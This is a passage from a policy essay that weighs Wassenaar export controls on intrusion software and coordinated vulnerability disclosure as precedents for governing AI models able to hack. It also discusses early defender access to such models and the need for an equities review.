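Some writers find export controls on intrusion software more instructive. In 2013, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added items related to such software to their control list, after reports that Western companies' products had aided human rights abuses around the time of the Arab Spring. According to *Regulating Commercial Spyware Through Export Controls* (Korzak, 2025), the US Commerce Department proposed its version in 2015, and security companies and researchers objected that it would also restrict tools for testing networks and reporting flaws. The government dropped the proposal and renegotiated the controls with the other members, who agreed to exemptions for defenders in 2016 and 2017. The United States did not adopt the amended controls until 2021. A similar eight-year delay would make a control on a particular AI model useless.

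The EU acted sooner, yet a European Parliament inquiry found that several member states had used Pegasus in violation of EU law. Korzak also identifies problems that better wording could not have solved. The Wassenaar Arrangement had 42 members in 2025, not including Israel or China, and each member applies the control list in its own way.

Moussouris, who helped renegotiate the controls, thinks the June restrictions on AI repeated the mistake. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argues that the harm continued after the government lifted the restrictions, because Anthropic's new safeguards sent some routine coding requests to a weaker model. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) had already used Wassenaar as a cautionary example. It compared AI with cryptography, which also runs on ordinary computers and can protect as well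 as harm.

That comparison is weaker for today's closed frontier models because training one takes an enormous amount of hardware, whereas a programmer can rebuild a cipher from a published description. Export controls on hardware work reasonably well when governments can trace it, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026). *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats Wassenaar as a possible starting point for controlling the computing power behind AI, but only if governments make the arrangement much stronger.

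Moussouris's claim that export controls do nothing to slow attackers is too strong, given how far behind Kimi K3 was in July. But the controls also strain relations with allies. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that America's ability to deny others its GPS signal helped to persuade Europe to build its own system, Galileo. Allies that lose access to American AI without warning have a similar reason to look for alternatives.

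The Wassenaar Arrangement is probably a better guide than the rules on government hacking for defining dual-use tools and controlling their spread. It offers little guidance on overseeing how a government uses those tools at home, because it covers only transfers.

Coordinated disclosure, in which researchers report software flaws privately so that makers can fix them before they become public, is a more cooperative precedent. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes adapting this practice to AI. Developers and researchers would report a dangerous new capability to a coordinator, which would alert the agencies and companies able to prepare defences.

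In a paper Aspen Digital published in May 2026, four Comcast employees propose public rules for who gets early access to models that can hack, what participants must do in return, and how access should expand. Comcast runs communications networks and might benefit from such rules, but the employees make a good point that no single developer knows all the technology that critical infrastructure depends on.

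The analogy with coordinated disclosure is imperfect because a fix can end the danger from a software flaw, while early access to an AI model helps defenders only until attackers have a similar one. Coordinated disclosure has also never stopped governments from keeping secret the flaws they find themselves, which is why the United States needed an equities review. A scheme for sharing AI models with defenders would need a similar review if intelligence agencies took part, since they could use their early access to prepare attacks.
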